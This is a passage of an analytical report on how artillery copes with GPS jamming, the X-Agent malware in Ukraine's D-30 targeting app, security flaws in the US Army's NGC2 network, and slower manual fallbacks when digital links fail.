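- Better receivers: guided bombs dropped by Ukrainian aircraft began missing by between 20 metres and more than a kilometre within weeks of their introduction in February 2023. An improved version arrived in May. Russia then stepped up its jamming and the hit rate reached a low in July, although it stayed above 60 per cent for much of the year.
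- Other means of navigation: Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile also compares the ground below with a stored map, which makes it harder to mislead.
- Attacking the jammers: Ukrainian drones sometimes destroy known jammers before a rocket strike. This has worked in some cases, but it puts an extra task in front of the mission.
- Weapons without guidance: in January 2024 Ukraine's command asked for old unguided rockets with cluster munitions, which cover an area wide enough to make up for an imprecise shot.

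None of these is likely to last. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that worked in 2024 to lose their effect within a year as Russia adapted. Because last month's hit rate may be badly out of date, a fire direction officer who chooses a guided shell needs recent information on jamming near the target, such as the information the 25th Infantry Division began sharing with its artillery staff in Hawaii.

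Jamming of satellite navigation affects guns less if they have inertial navigation, which needs no satellites. The target's coordinates may still be wrong if they came from a drone that was being jammed.

### Malware in the D-30 app

Breaking into an artillery network can be more useful to an enemy than shutting it down, because a working network reveals where the guns are. In December 2016 CrowdStrike reported that someone had hidden malware called X-Agent in copies of Sherstyuk's app, which calculated settings for the D-30 howitzer. The infected copies had circulated on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014. X-Agent could collect a phone's messages and rough location. CrowdStrike attributed the malware to Fancy Bear, a hacking group the company links to Russian military intelligence, because it knew of no one else who used X-Agent.

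CrowdStrike then drew a much bolder inference, that the malware may have helped Russian forces find Ukraine's D-30s. Sherstyuk had said in press interviews that there were about 9,000 users, and open sources suggested that Ukraine had lost over 80 per cent of its D-30s in two years, a higher share than of any other artillery piece.

Ukrainian military officials denied both the losses and any connection with the app, according to *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)*, a summary by NATO's cyber defence centre, CCDCOE. In March 2017 CrowdStrike corrected the figure of 80 per cent, citing a new estimate by Henry Boyd of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, that Ukraine had lost between 15 and 20 per cent of its pre-war D-30s in combat. His estimate excludes a naval infantry battalion in Crimea that Russia captured whole.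 CrowdStrike put the correction at the top of its page but left the old figure further down.

The correction removes the main reason to think the malware had a large effect. It does not affect the finding that the malware existed, which rests on an analysis of the program. The figure of 9,000 users is also a poor guide to the number of victims, because it refers to the original app and nobody has established how many people installed an infected copy.

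Even after a successful infection, the separatist forces may have learned only which village a battery was near, not which tree line to shell. CCDCOE thinks they would also have needed drones to find the exact positions. The malware could have helped them decide where to send the drones, and the stolen messages and contact lists could have revealed how a unit was organised. CrowdStrike did not compare the losses of units with infected phones with those of similar units without them, as an analyst would have to do to show that the malware caused Ukraine to lose guns.

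The attack was possible because soldiers downloaded the app from forums, where a false copy looked much like the real one. An army can largely prevent this by distributing software through one official channel and having each device check a digital signature before installing anything. This is harder for programs written by volunteers, which became popular because soldiers could get them without waiting for the army.

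### The NGC2 security memo

On 5 September 2025, ten days before the 4th Infantry Division fired its first live cannon shot through NGC2, an Army technology official wrote that the prototype should count as "very high risk". Gabriele Chiulli, the author of the internal memo, thought an adversary could well gain lasting access to the network without anyone noticing. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* carries the Reuters account of his findings:

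- Access control: any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or need.
- Logging: the system kept no record of what users did.
- Outside software: the platform hosted applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

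Together, the first two findings are serious for artillery. A shared data store holds the positions of friendly guns, the list of targets and the areas where nobody may fire. If every user can open all of it, one stolen tablet or disloyal soldier exposes the whole formation. If a user could also change a record, investigators would have no log to show whether a wrong coordinate was a typing error or sabotage. Without a log, they also could not use the system to check how carefully officers approve missions.

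The number of vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Automated scans often flag weaknesses that nobody could exploit in practice, so 200 unassessed items may include many dangerous faults or hardly any.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that the problems had already been dealt with in the normal course of development. Palantir, which supplies part of the system, said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform, but Chiulli had raised concerns about the whole system. His superior, Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and fixing such flaws. He said developers had fixed many within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had flaws, The Sunday Guardian reports.

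These replies are plausible, because security reviews are meant to find faults in prototypes, and adding access rules and a log is routine work. But the assurances about the repairs came from the manufacturers and the Army office responsible for approving the system.

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the Army was putting every application through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers used it, and that some vendors were left out because they could not meet the requirements. Army Cyber Command, which is separate from the developers, had assessed the network's defences alongside its tests for a year. During one recent test, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in an application and automatically isolated the application while staff investigated.

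That is a clear improvement on a system that could not monitor its users' activity, but the Army is describing its own checks and has not published the results. An Army test report on exercises in early 2026, cited by GAO, deferred a vulnerability review and degraded-network trials to later events. GAO's own audit examined the programme's schedule and cost and did not test its security. An outside team allowed to attack the network during an exercise and publish at least a summary would provide better evidence than more assurances.

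Security measures can interrupt a fire mission. If monitoring tools isolate the application that calculates gun settings, the battery loses access to it, just as it would in a crash. An early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had vendors replace this with a single login and additional background controls. The change saves time on every mission, but if an enemy captures a tablet that is logged in, the background controls have to protect it.

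### Working without the network

Armies prepare for these failures with a series of fallbacks, each slower than the one before, starting with another communication path. GAO lists several for NGC2, including high-frequency radios, radios that link ground units with aircraft, and satellite links designed to resist jamming. The earlier interim network also used antennas for satellites in both low and high orbits, and tethered drones that lifted antennas to extend radio range. These paths differ enough that one software fault is unlikely to stop them all, but they may share a generator, and a jammer close to the command post could affect several at once.

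The next fallback is to calculate locally. NGC2's infrastructure is supposed to work with or without the cloud (remote servers that units reach over the network). A Paladin can calculate its own settings, and Ukrainian crews can do so on a tablet with no connection. However, the clearance check becomes unreliable offline because the maps of friendly troops and protected sites stop updating.

If data links fail altogether, soldiers can read the coordinates and fire orders over a voice radio and have the receiver read them back. This catches many misheard numbers but takes time, and a long voice transmission gives the enemy longer to locate the radio. A field telephone cable avoids jamming and detection, but the battery must stay in one place long enough to lay it, and shells can cut it. If the computers fail too, the fire direction centre has to use charts and printed firing tables.

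The delay depends on the unit, but the fast-clearance version of the earlier counterfire example gives a rough idea. The assumed additions are 20 seconds for each of two voice messages, 60 seconds for clearance by voice instead of 15, and 90 seconds for calculation by hand instead of 10.

| What the unit has lost | Total time | Shell lands |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 175 seconds | 5 seconds before the howitzer leaves |
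| Digital fire orders | 215 seconds | 35 seconds after |
| Digital clearance as well | 260 seconds | 80 seconds after |
| The ballistic computers as well | 340 seconds | 160 seconds after |

The first loss alone is enough to miss the target. Even a very good team that calculated by hand in 30 seconds would only reduce the last total to 280 seconds. If an army loses its network, reactive counterfire against a crew that moves quickly is therefore the task it is most likely to lose too. It could still fire on a trench or a bridge, but more slowly.

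Preparation can recover some of the lost time. While the network still works, the staff can clear likely targets in advance and send the firing settings to the guns, so that a single code word over the radio can start a mission. Like other deliberate targeting, this works less well when the enemy moves. The settings also go out of date as the weather changes, and the clearance does too as friendly troops move.

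It is hard to judge whether units still train for all this. The US Army holds an annual field exercise that focuses on interrupted and degraded communications, but GAO describes it as a chance to try out technology, and it does not show how quickly a battery can work by hand. During the desert exercise of July 2026, when NGC2 sometimes lost its connection, some soldiers kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because, according to Axios, they were still learning to use their tablets. This useful habit may disappear once the tablets become familiar.

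Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than training. DefenseScoop reports that the Army wants NGC2 to make command posts smaller and harder to detect. A smaller post is more likely to survive, but it has fewer people to plot targets, relay messages and check calculations when the system fails. TACFIRE battalions had the same difficulty. The Army could test how much this matters by cutting a battalion's network without warning during an exercise and timing the next twenty fire missions.
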